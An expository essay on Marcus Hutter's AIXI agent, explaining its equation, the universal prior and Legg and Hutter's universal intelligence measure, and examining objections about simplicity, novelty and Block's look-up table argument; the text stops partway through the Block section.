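# Is AIXI intelligent? The standard objections and the answers to them

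## What AIXI is and what has been said against it

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent that no computer can run exactly. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed it in the late 1990s by combining decision theory, which covers how to act when the probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of induction, which covers how to predict when they are not. The agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. It considers every computable hypothesis about them, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The name spells out AIξ, where the Greek letter ξ (xi) stands for those weights.

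Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, offered what he called strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) still calls it the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behaviour. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, puts AIXI at the far end of the scale of machine intelligence, beyond any system anyone could build. Critics answer that the definition is too simple to be intelligence, that it is not new, or that it rests on false assumptions about the world.

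### The agent and its environment

In Hutter's set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a reward (a number). A policy is a rule that specifies the agent's next action for every possible history of actions and percepts. This is the standard framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and reward.

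*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates actions, observations and rewards with a guessing game. Someone tosses two fifty-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A right guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess 1 every time, since one head comes up half the time and each of the other results only a quarter of the time. A more careful player would also keep count of the results in case the coins are biased.

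Legg and Hutter use reward to give an agent its goal. They wanted a way to inform the agent of its task without presupposing language, and they borrowed one from animal training, where a dog learns a trick because it gets treats for doing it. In a narrow sense, every agent in this framework has the same goal, to collect reward. The environment determines what the agent has to do to collect it, such as winning at chess or solving a puzzle.

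An agent that already knew the probabilities of its environment would only need to weigh every possible future by its probability and pick the action that leads to the most reward on average. Hutter calls this informed agent AIμ, where μ (mu) is the true environment, and presents it as standard decision theory. An agent that does not know μ has a harder problem, which computing power alone would not solve. Hutter (2005) points out in *Universal Artificial Intelligence* that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because nobody has written down exactly what the problem of driving is.

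### Programs, complexity and the universal prior

Hutter used the theory of computation to represent the unknown environment. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape by fixed rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program, including those that imitate other Turing machines. Each of AIXI's hypotheses about the world is a program on such a machine that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts.

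An environment is computable if some program can calculate its percept probabilities to any chosen precision. A computable environment can therefore be random. No program prints a typical infinite sequence of coin tosses, but a very short program can assign each side a probability of one half, so the coin-tossing environment is computable.

Infinitely many programs fit any finite stretch of experience, so something other than the data has to decide between them. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a question of the kind found in intelligence tests: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Nearly everyone answers 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. People prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler. This preference for simpler rules is called Occam's razor, and AIXI needs an exact version of it.

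Kolmogorov complexity supplies the exactness. The complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal Turing machine U:

$$K(x) := \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here p is a program and ℓ(p) is its length. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long irregular string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. Similarly, the complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes its probabilities.

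Changing the universal machine U adds at most a constant to the length of an object's shortest program, because a translating program can be put in front of every old program. That constant, the length of the translator, is negligible for long objects but can matter for short ones, and Legg and Hutter concede that a change of machine can alter which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be small for simple machines and capable agents, and knew of no elegant way to remove it.

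Solomonoff derived probabilities from complexity by imagining a universal machine that takes random coin flips as its program. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program of ℓ bits is 2 to the power of minus ℓ. The resulting universal prior gives a computable hypothesis of complexity K a starting weight of about 2⁻ᴷ. A hypothesis that takes ten bits to state starts with a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes twenty bits starts with about one in a million. No computable hypothesis starts at zero. As percepts come in, the agent uses Bayes' rule to shift weight from hypotheses that made the actual percepts unlikely to those that made them likely.

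### The equation

AIXI is the informed agent with the universal prior in the place of the true probabilities. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, describes the move as essentially the same trick that Solomonoff had used for prediction, now applied to an agent whose choices affect what happens next. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole definition in one line. In cycle k, out of a lifetime of m cycles, AIXI takes the action

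$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards. It is easiest to read from the right.

The letter q stands for a program that might be the environment. The condition under the last sum picks out the programs that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, print exactly the percepts o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. The early part of that sequence has already happened, so the condition excludes any program that gets the past wrong, which is the only way AIXI learns. Each remaining program contributes 2 to the power of minus its length, and the total is the weight of that future. These weights do not add up to one. Dividing them by their total would turn them into probabilities, but it would scale every action's value equally and so would not change which action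 AIXI chooses. The programs are deterministic, and the formula represents random environments as mixtures of deterministic ones.

The square bracket contains the reward that AIXI would collect from now until the end of its life. The remaining sums and "max" symbols alternate because an agent acts, sees what happens, and only then acts again. Each sum averages over the percepts that the environment might return, and each "max" picks the best action at that point. The first symbol, "arg max", means that AIXI takes the first action of the best of these branching plans. In the next cycle, it repeats the calculation with the new percept added to its history.

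The user chooses the sets of possible actions and percepts, the universal machine U, and the lifetime m. These choices determine AIXI's behaviour, except for how it breaks ties. Choosing m is a value judgement. Legg compares an agent that earns 0.5 in every cycle with one that averages 0.1 for ninety cycles while it explores, then earns 1 in every cycle. The first agent leads by 50 to 19 after 100 cycles but trails by 500 to 919 after 1,000. Which is better depends on how much one cares about the long run. Some versions of AIXI replace the fixed lifetime with discount factors that give less weight to more distant rewards.

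### Two hypotheses and ten steps

As a small example of how the equation works, suppose that only two hypotheses are left, A with a weight of 0.8 and B with a weight of 0.2. (The universal prior produces this ratio of four to one when A's program is two bits shorter than B's.) The agent can take action L or action R. L gives a reward of 0.5 per step under both hypotheses. R gives a reward of 1 per step if B is true and 0 if A is true. Ten steps remain.

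AIXI tries R first because a single try reveals which hypothesis is true. The expected payment on that step is only 0.2, against a certain 0.5 for L. If R pays, which has a probability of 0.2, the agent stays with R and collects 10 in all. If R pays nothing, the agent takes L for the remaining nine steps, at 0.5 each, and collects 4.5. The average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.6, which is more than the 5 it would earn by always taking L.

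The alternation of "max" and sum causes this. An agent that had to fix all ten actions in advance would never choose R, because each R in a fixed list lowers the expected total by 0.3. Trying R is worthwhile only for an agent that can change its later actions after seeing the result, and the equation includes the value of that later choice in the value of the first action.

With n steps left, always taking L earns 0.5n and trying R first earns 0.6n − 0.4.

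| Steps left | Always L | Try R once, then choose well |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

At four steps the two plans tie, and with fewer than four the agent does not bother to find out.

AIXI's definition includes no instruction to explore. Many practical learning programs need one, such as a bonus for novelty or a rule to act at random one time in ten. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI values an exploratory action only as far as it expects the knowledge to increase its reward, and that it stops exploring once it is sure enough of its environment. Whether it explores therefore depends on the starting weights. If B's weight is w, trying R is worthwhile only when more than (1 − w)/w steps remain. That is more than 4 steps when w is 0.2, and more than 99 when w is 0.01. An agent that starts out nearly certain of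 A may never learn that it was wrong, and the starting weights depend in part on which universal machine its designer picked.

### Universal intelligence

AIXI came first, and a measure of intelligence grew out of it. Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then replaced each part of the sentence with mathematics. The universal intelligence of an agent with policy π is

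$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ and represents its "ability to achieve goals". The sum over E represents the "wide range of environments", and the factor 2⁻ᴷ gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. Because the weights add up to no more than 1, every score lies between 0 and 1.

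Some of the resulting rankings are what one would expect. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that keeps a table of which action has earned reward after which observation does better, and one that also looks two rewards ahead does better still. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, scores almost nothing, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and the machine can do nothing else. Legg writes in his thesis that an agent that can learn only to predict endless zeros or endless ones would outrank Deep Blue, since those two environments have very short programs and so large weights. He admits that this is counterintuitive, but replies that such cases arise only with artificial constructions, since any human who can play chess can also spot a row of zeros. Legg and Hutter do not know how well people would score, but they suspect that the human brain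 may be too specialised to do especially well.

A version of AIXI adapted to bounded rewards gets the top score on Legg and Hutter's measure. This follows from the definitions, because the measure scores agents by their expected reward under the universal prior, and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises it. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score therefore cannot show that AIXI is intelligent unless there are separate grounds for thinking that the measure captures intelligence.

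### The objections

Legg and Hutter presented their work on posters at several conferences and in a half-hour talk, and wrote down the criticisms they heard most often. Eight of them appear in *Universal Intelligence*. They aim at the measure, but most apply to AIXI as well. A slide from the course that Hutter taught on the subject has a similar list for AIXI itself, with some additions. Together they come to this:

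- A few simple equations cannot capture intelligence, so AIXI is obviously wrong.
- AIXI is obviously right, and everybody knew it already. It is reinforcement learning with Occam's razor and a little complexity theory mixed in.
- The assumption that the environment is computable is too strong. The physical world may contain processes that no program can simulate.
- The assumption that total reward stays below a fixed bound is unrealistic. The universe is under no obligation to respect such a limit.
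- A machine could pass for intelligent by looking up every answer in a gigantic table. The philosopher Ned Block used this case against the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, and it threatens any standard that considers only outward behaviour.
- A system could behave perfectly and understand nothing. John Searle's example is a man in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing a word of the language.
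- AIXI lacks consciousness, or creativity, imagination, emotion, love or a soul.
- AIXI has no free will, since an equation settles everything it does.
- Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true sentence unproved. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argue that humans can see the truth of such a sentence and that no machine can, so that no machine could match a human mind.
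- AIXI is not intelligent because it cannot choose its goals.
- The No-Free-Lunch theorems show that all learning or search methods perform equally when one averages evenly over all possible problems. A universally intelligent agent is therefore impossible.

Several researchers include limited knowledge or resources in their definition of intelligence. Pei Wang defines it as adapting to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources", which would exclude AIXI because it has unlimited computing power. Genewein and colleagues themselves list shortcomings of the theory: AIXI is uncomputable, the environments it considers do not include AIXI itself, and average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for a system that has to be useful in this one.

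Almost all of these objections come from accounts by AIXI's own defenders, and the wording reflects that. "Obviously wrong" is hardly an argument, and a critic who held that view would want to put it better. The slide's one-line complaint about goals likewise comes with no explanation of why an intelligent agent should have to choose its own.

### Three separate questions

Some objections deny that AIXI's behaviour would be intelligent, some that AIXI is the best possible agent, and some that anyone could build it. A person can consistently accept one of these denials and reject the others. For example, a chess player that searches every line of play to the end of the game could not play better, but no computer is fast enough to run it, and people disagree over whether exhaustive search counts as intelligence. Hutter compares AIXI to this ideal player, as the standard that practical programs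 approximate.

Whether AIXI's behaviour would be intelligent depends partly on what the word means and partly on what AIXI would do. Definitions and the history of how psychologists and computer scientists have used the word are relevant to its meaning. Thought experiments like Block's table and Searle's room are too, because they test whether good behaviour is enough. The objections about consciousness, free will and goals also concern the meaning, and so does the view that intelligence means coping with scarce resources. Mathematics can establish what AIXI would do. For instance, the ten-step example proves that AIXI sometimes explores, but not that exploring for the sake of reward amounts to curiosity. The objection that everybody already knew it is about Hutter's originality, and someone who makes it may well accept that AIXI is intelligent.

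Whether AIXI is the best possible agent depends on what it is supposed to be best at. Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI does not earn the most reward in every environment, but that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Proofs are the right evidence for such claims, and for stronger ones, such as that AIXI eventually acts as well as an agent that knew the true environment from the start. In 2003 Hutter presented universal optimality as a claim he expected to hold, not as a theorem. The No-Free-Lunch theorems are also proofs, but they average with equal weights, and the dispute is over whether that average is relevant to AIXI's, which uses unequal weights. Physics also matters, because a guarantee covering all computable environments is less useful if the actual world is not among them. If Lucas and Penrose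 are right, there is at least one task at which people can outdo any program.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute its weights exactly. Hutter grants this, and calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". How closely a real program can approach it, and with how much computation, is still an open question that experiments can help answer. By 2012 a scaled-down version had learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. These results are evidence about AIXI only to the extent that the program succeeds for the reasons AIXI would. A program that can consider only a narrow class of hypotheses may succeed because its designers chose a class that suits the games.

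## Arguments from definition and history: too simple, or already known

Legg and Hutter most often heard two contradictory complaints. Some people said that an equation obviously cannot define intelligence, and others said that the equation was obviously right and already well known. The first group seldom gave a reason, even when Legg or Hutter followed a critic out of the conference centre and down the street to ask for one. But there is a reasonable case for their position. In 2003 Hutter described a common view among AI researchers that intelligence comes from combining many methods and a great deal of explicit knowledge in the right way. If that is so, a formula that fits on one line must leave most of intelligence out.

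### Ten definitions and one sentence

Legg and Hutter's main answer is that they began with what psychologists mean by "intelligence". They took ten expert definitions of human intelligence and looked for common features. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, wrote of judgement, good sense and the ability to adapt to circumstances. W. F. Dearborn defined intelligence as "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", and W. V. Bingham defined it as the ability to solve new problems. David Wechsler, whose tests are still widely used, defined it as the ability to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment. Robert Sternberg defined it as skill in achieving whatever one wants from life, such as good grades or a career in basketball.

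All ten definitions describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. Most mention success or profit, which presupposes some goal without specifying it. They also stress learning and new situations, which implies that the individual does not fully know its surroundings in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features in the sentence about achieving goals in a wide range of environments.

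The agreement among the ten is weaker evidence than it looks, because Legg and Hutter chose definitions they thought shared a similar perspective. The definitions that fit less well are a better test. A statement signed by 52 experts lists abilities such as reasoning, planning and abstract thinking. Legg and Hutter reply that intelligence is the effect of such abilities, and that a machine might get the same effect from abilities humans lack. They reject Lewis Terman's definition of intelligence as the ability to think abstractly because it only moves the problem to defining abstract thought. V. A. C. Henmon included "knowledge possessed", and they ask whether a library would then be intelligent.

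James Drever's dictionary entry is harder to reconcile with Legg and Hutter's informal definition. Drever wrote that intelligence is present where an individual is "aware, however dimly, of the relevance of his behaviour to an objective". Legg and Hutter count this entry as similar to their own because it mentions an objective and new situations, but they do not discuss the word "aware", and nothing in their definition corresponds to it. Someone who thinks that intelligence requires awareness will therefore object to the informal definition, even before it is formalized.

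### From the sentence to the formula

Legg and Hutter then replaced each part of the sentence with a term of the formula. The agent became a policy, which might belong to a computer program or to a person pressing buttons on a keyboard, and goals became rewards. They allow that a being with no goals might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but set the case aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequences.

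Legg and Hutter formalised "ability to achieve" as expected total reward, so they had to decide how to weigh early rewards against late ones. A common solution is to discount future rewards, but with a discount factor of 0.95 per cycle an agent looks only about 20 cycles ahead. Whatever the limit, some tasks need a longer view. Looking five moves ahead, for example, is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter did not want to build one time scale into the definition of intelligence, so they admitted only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each environment then sets its own balance between early and late rewards.

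For the "wide range of environments" they took every computable environment that meets this condition, because they wanted the range to be wide enough to reward flexibility. They point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. They left out incomputable environments partly because no computer could run a test in one, and partly because most would contain little structure for an agent to learn.

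The formula cannot give infinitely many environments equal weight, and neither the sentence nor the ten definitions supplies unequal weights. Legg and Hutter used Occam's razor to set them. Intelligence tests already reward its use, with questions such as which number comes after 2, 4, 6, 8.

They also describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player who answers yes gets the note, and one who answers no loses it. An intelligent player soon answers yes every time. In the thirteenth round, the questioner shoots anyone who answers yes, so only a player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern survives. Legg and Hutter say that yes was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. Their weights are meant to make a preference for simple explanations succeed on average, even though it sometimes fails.

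The game is a good argument for giving simple environments more weight, but it does not show how much more. Legg and Hutter halve the weight for each extra bit in an environment's program, because a bit has two possible values. Quartering it would also favour simple environments, but would rank some pairs of agents differently. Their weights also depend on an environment's complexity rather than its difficulty. A complex environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does is easy, but the formula still gives it little weight.

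Legg and Hutter say the result deserves to be called intelligence as long as the informal sentence is reasonable and each step of the translation holds. The steps for agent, environment and reward follow the sentence closely. The weights are an addition supported by separate arguments, so a critic can accept every expert definition on the list and still reject the formula.

### Simple rules and complex results

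Hutter's second answer to the charge that AIXI is too simple is that short rules can have very complex results. One of his examples from 2012 is the rule z → z² + c, which means squaring a number, adding a constant, and repeating. Plotting the constants for which the results don't grow without limit produces a fractal, a picture with new detail at every magnification. The equations of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, are also short, and all of chemistry follows from them. Hutter sees no reason in advance why ideal rational behaviour should not have a short description too, though he expects a model of human intelligence to be messy.

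This refutes the argument that anything complex must have a long definition. It doesn't show that AIXI's equation is the right short definition, since infinitely many short equations describe nothing of interest. Physicists accept quantum electrodynamics because they can derive results from it and check them against measurements. A similar test for AIXI would be to derive the recognised features of intelligence from its equation.

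The fractal comparison also doesn't answer the objection that intelligence requires a lot of knowledge. However intricate the picture looks, a short program draws it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low, and repeating the formula would never produce knowledge such as a French vocabulary. The better reply is that AIXI would get its knowledge from its percepts. Hutter describes an AIXI-controlled robot as "born" with essentially no knowledge of the world. It would have to learn vision, language and movement from scratch, and without a teacher to guide it at first, it would run out of battery. The equation is short because it describes only the learner, and a description of what AIXI learns could be as long as the world requires.

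The mathematical definition of randomness is a closer precedent than either fractals or chemistry, though Legg and Hutter mention it for another purpose, to explain why a definition need not be a practical test. Informally, a random sequence is one without any pattern. Per Martin-Löf made this idea exact in the 1960s, and his definition turned out to be equivalent to saying that no program much shorter than the sequence can produce it. So a vague concept got a short formal definition, and one reason to trust it is that two different approaches gave equivalent results. Universal intelligence has less support of this kind, because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from AIXI's equations. A derivation from axioms of rational choice would be a second approach, and Hutter reported in 2012 that work on one had begun.

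Hutter himself raised the most serious version of the objection. In 2003 he considered the possibility that evolution has stored the results of an enormous computation in our genes, and that these results guide human reasoning. He compared them to Ω, the probability that a universal machine running a random program eventually stops. The first n binary digits of Ω are enough to work out which programs of up to n bits stop, which no general method can do for all programs. Finding those digits takes time that grows faster than any computable function of n. If human intelligence depends on something like this, Hutter wrote, intelligence could be complicated after all, and nobody could derive an efficient program from a simple definition of it.

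Ω is an extreme example, because evolution could hardly have found many of its digits either. The weaker claim, that evolution has found useful shortcuts no one could quickly rediscover, is plausible because evolution has been running for billions of years. Such shortcuts would make it harder to turn AIXI into a working program, but they would not undermine the definition, which concerns what the best behaviour is and not how long it takes to compute.

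### What follows from the equation

Planning follows directly from AIXI's equation, which compares whole branching futures. For example, Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where an agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward or climb for none. After climbing, it always slides down in the next cycle for a larger reward. In cycle k, resting earns 2 to the power of −(k + 4) and sliding earns 2 to the power of −k. An agent that rests in the first two cycles collects 1/32 + 1/64, or 3/64. One that climbs and slides collects 0 + 1/4, or 16/64. A learner that considers only the next reward will rest every time, and one that looks two rewards ahead will climb. AIXI looks ahead to the end of its life, so it also climbs once it has learned how the slide works, without any separate instruction to plan.

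Learning from reward is just as direct, since each new percept rules out some of the programs. Exploration comes from the two together, as in the ten-step example.

Showing that AIXI can learn from a teacher's examples takes more argument. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the report that introduced AIXI in 2000, Hutter imagines a teacher with 18 objects that vary in size (big or small), color (red, green or blue) and shape (square, triangular or round). The teacher first shows the agent pairs of objects and properties, and then shows an object with the property missing. A short program that predicts the pairs well has to contain the rule that connects objects with properties. The agent then has to learn from its rewards only that it should fill in the missing property correctly, which takes a few bits however complicated the rule is. If the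 teacher never showed complete pairs, the agent would have to learn the entire rule from rewards, at no more than one bit per right-or-wrong answer. Hutter offered this argument as motivation, and it relies on an assumption that he called plausible.

For most other features of intelligence there is less. In 2012 Hutter went through them one at a time and said that most of his claims about them had yet to be addressed. His assessments come to this:

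| Feature | Status in 2012 |
|---|---|
| Planning, learning from reward, memory | Built into the definition |
| Learning from a teacher | Follows, by an argument of the kind above |
| Prediction | Expected to be optimal, but with only weak and limited proofs |
| Pattern recognition | Reduces to prediction |
| Associating similar things | How it would work in AIXI is unexplored |
| Logical reasoning | Expected to emerge if it helps to collect reward |
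| Creativity | Expected, but not formalised, proved or even shown by example |
| Self-awareness | Open, even in the technical sense of having a model of oneself |
| Consciousness | Left to philosophers |

When Hutter expects a feature to emerge in AIXI, he usually reasons that the feature is useful and that an agent which maximises reward will do whatever is useful. For instance, creative people tend to be more successful, so AIXI should be highly creative. This is suggestive, but people may need creativity because they cannot check every possibility. AIXI can, so it might reach the same results by enumeration. Similarly, a person uses logic to deduce that a route through a maze is blocked and avoid having to try it, whereas AIXI could run every program that describes the maze. The argument from usefulness therefore supports claims about AIXI's results better than claims about how it gets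 them. This is not a problem under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which covers only results.

Hutter's early claims went further. In 2000 he wrote that AIXI "does not lack any important known property of intelligence", apart from computational aspects. In the same passage he called it pure speculation that the remaining methods of AI would turn up inside AIXI's programs. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) listed creativity, deduction, analogy, language and several other traits that should be investigated mathematically. By the standard physicists apply to their own short equations, AIXI has passed the test for planning, exploration and learning from reward, but as of 2012 nobody had carried out the test for creativity, logic or self-awareness.

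### What AIXI inherited

People who say AIXI was already known have a point about its parts. Hutter himself traces AIXI to two theories, which he describes as otherwise unconnected.

The older one concerns decisions. It goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and Richard Bellman's *Dynamic Programming* (1957). Bellman's central equation gives the value U of being in a situation i:

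$$U(i) = R(i) + \max_{a}\sum_{j} M^{a}_{ij}\,U(j)$$

R is the reward in situation i, and M is the probability that action a leads from there to situation j. So the value of a situation is its own reward plus the average value of what comes next, provided that the agent picks the best action. Repeatedly substituting the equation into itself produces the alternating "max" and sum symbols of AIXI's definition. In the 2000 report, Hutter showed that his informed agent, AIμ, is a case of Bellman's equation in which each situation is the agent's complete history. He wrote that there was "nothing remarkable or new" in it. Because a complete history never occurs twice, many practical methods don't work here, since they learn the value of a situation by returning to it.

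Control engineers had also studied what to do when the probabilities are unknown. Bellman published *Adaptive Control Processes* in 1961, and P. R. Kumar and Pravin Varaiya published a textbook on stochastic adaptive control in 1986. In Bayesian adaptive control, the controller gives weights to several hypotheses and plans with the weighted average, allowing for how each result would change the weights. This method is enough for the ten-step example in the previous section. AIXI's way of exploring therefore comes from earlier work, and an engineer with two hypotheses would arrive at the same plan without using Turing machines. Hutter says that control theorists mostly restricted themselves to linear systems with quadratic cost functions, which suit simple machines but are of no use for AI.

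The other theory is about prediction. Ray Solomonoff published the universal prior in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference* (1964), and Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the closely related measure of complexity in 1965 and 1966. Solomonoff's prior assigns a weight to any sequence of symbols x:

$$M(x_1\ldots x_n)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x_1\ldots x_n*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The star means anything may follow. Hutter's version is the last sum in AIXI's equation. Apart from the star, the only difference is that Hutter's programs read the agent's actions as they run.

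### What was new in 2000 and 2007

Hutter's new step was to extend Solomonoff's prior to actions and put it into Bellman's equation in place of the true probabilities. He openly acknowledged that the step was short, remarking that the definition "could not be easier". He later said that Bayesians routinely replace unknown probabilities with a weighted mixture of hypotheses, so that part was not new. His addition was the particular mixture, which covers every computable environment, so the designer does not have to choose a class of models.

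Hutter's bibliography dates the 62-page first report to March 2000. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000), from December of that year, presents the same idea more briefly as a unification of the two theories. Both also contain a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length.

The combination was easy to write down, but it left Hutter with more to prove than an idea everybody already knew would have. Solomonoff's guarantees for prediction did not simply carry over to an agent that acts. They needed new proofs, and the guarantees Hutter had by 2009 were much weaker. For example, he found that AIXI does not turn into Solomonoff's predictor even when it is rewarded for correct predictions, partly because the prior gives probabilities for percepts but not for the agent's own actions. He could prove only a weak bound on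 its errors, in a very limited setting.

The dates also count against the complaint. Bellman's and Solomonoff's parts were both in print by 1964, but Legg and Hutter say that nobody had combined them this way before AIXI. Solomonoff came close in 1986, when he applied his prior to finding the minimum of a function. The 36-year gap before AIXI does not show that the step was difficult, because few people may have wanted to take it. Hutter suggests as much in a short history of the field that he admits is a caricature. Solomonoff attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually considered the birthplace of AI, and favoured an approach based on probability and induction. Marvin Minsky and others, who favoured logic, soon dominated the field. If that is roughly right, the idea was far from common knowledge among AI researchers, though it may have seemed obvious to the few who worked on both reinforcement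 learning and Kolmogorov complexity.

The 2007 measure had closer predecessors. Chaitin suggested in 1982 that complexity theory might provide a formal test of intelligence. In 1998 José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the C-Test, in which the test-taker supplies the missing letter in a sequence. Each question is rated by a computable form of complexity; the sequence a, d, g, j, with the answer m, has a complexity of 9. People have taken the C-Test, with sensible results, but there are no such results for universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter criticise the C-Test for testing only passive prediction, and say that their measure can be seen as extending it to agents whose actions affect their environment, much as AIXI extends Solomonoff's predictor. They contributed a single score in place of Hutter's ranking of agents, the argument from expert definitions, and a survey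 of rival tests. The argument from definitions is the most important of these, because Hutter's reports of 2000 describe an optimal agent without much discussion of why optimality should count as intelligence.

### Whether reinforcement learning is the real dispute

Legg and Hutter largely grant the complaint about novelty. They say that the formula follows fairly directly if one already accepts reinforcement learning as the most general way to describe AI, but that not everybody does. This would explain how the formula could seem obviously true to people who accept that framework and obviously false to people who reject it, since the second group thinks the formula is about something other than intelligence.

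The usual argument for the framework is its generality. Legg and Hutter say that, with a little imagination, seemingly any game, problem or test fits into it. That is true, but control engineers use the same diagram under other names, and it fits a thermostat as well as a chess player. Being able to describe a task as collecting reward does not show that doing the task intelligently consists of collecting reward. An examiner can award marks for understanding a proof, for example, but the marks are only evidence of the understanding.

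Hutter took this step openly in 2000. He said that a definition covering every aspect of intelligence seemed difficult, observed that most if not all known aspects can be formulated as maximising some utility function, and concluded that it was sufficient to study goal-driven AI. A critic who thinks AIXI is too simple should object to this step, because it simplifies more than the one-line equation does.

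Legg and Hutter also note a practical disadvantage of using reward as a measure, which they take from animal research. An animal in a reward-based experiment has to find out what the task is as well as solve it, and the results don't separate the two abilities. A clever agent that is slow to discover what earns reward can look stupid. With people, the experimenter avoids this by explaining the task in words.

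The dispute is also about the universal prior, which someone can reject while completely accepting the reinforcement learning framework. They might reject it because an agent that does well in our world seems more intelligent than one that does well in the environments with the shortest programs. Deep Blue ranks below the agent that can predict only endless zeros or ones because of the prior, not the framework. Most reinforcement learning researchers use neither the universal prior nor anything like it, so accepting the framework commits them to very little about AIXI.

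The psychologists' definitions cannot settle whether AIXI is intelligent. The psychologists were writing about people, and sometimes animals, which have limited brains and goals of their own. They had no reason to say whether a being with unlimited time to compute, or one that learned its goals from a stream of numbers, would count as intelligent. Legg and Hutter's sentence fairly summarizes how many experts use the word for the cases they had in mind, which did not include AIXI. The publication dates don't settle the question either, since AIXI would be exactly as intelligent if Solomonoff had defined it in 1964.

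## Thought experiments about behaviour, understanding and efficiency

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence depends only on what an agent does. Philosophers have described machines that behave perfectly but seem unintelligent because of how they produce their behaviour. If those machines are indeed unintelligent, AIXI's top score under the definition is not enough to make it intelligent.

### Block's look-up table

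The test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950 relies on a human judge, and judges are easily fooled. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Ned Block therefore directed his objection at a stricter standard, which needs no judge and defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone might type.

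In 1981 Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that meets this standard. (John McCarthy had mentioned the idea in passing in 1956.) English has a finite number of words, so only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing. A large team of programmers records every such conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recordings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. It repeats the search with each new sentence. Block's argument is then short:

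1. Such a machine is logically possible.
2. It has the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone types.
3. It is not intelligent. In Block's words, it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
4. So the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its behaviour.

The size of Block's machine is not a good objection to the first premise. Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences in an hour-long conversation. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. But a claim about what intelligence is has to hold for every possible machine, including those nobody could build. Defenders of AIXI can hardly object to this, since nobody could build AIXI either.

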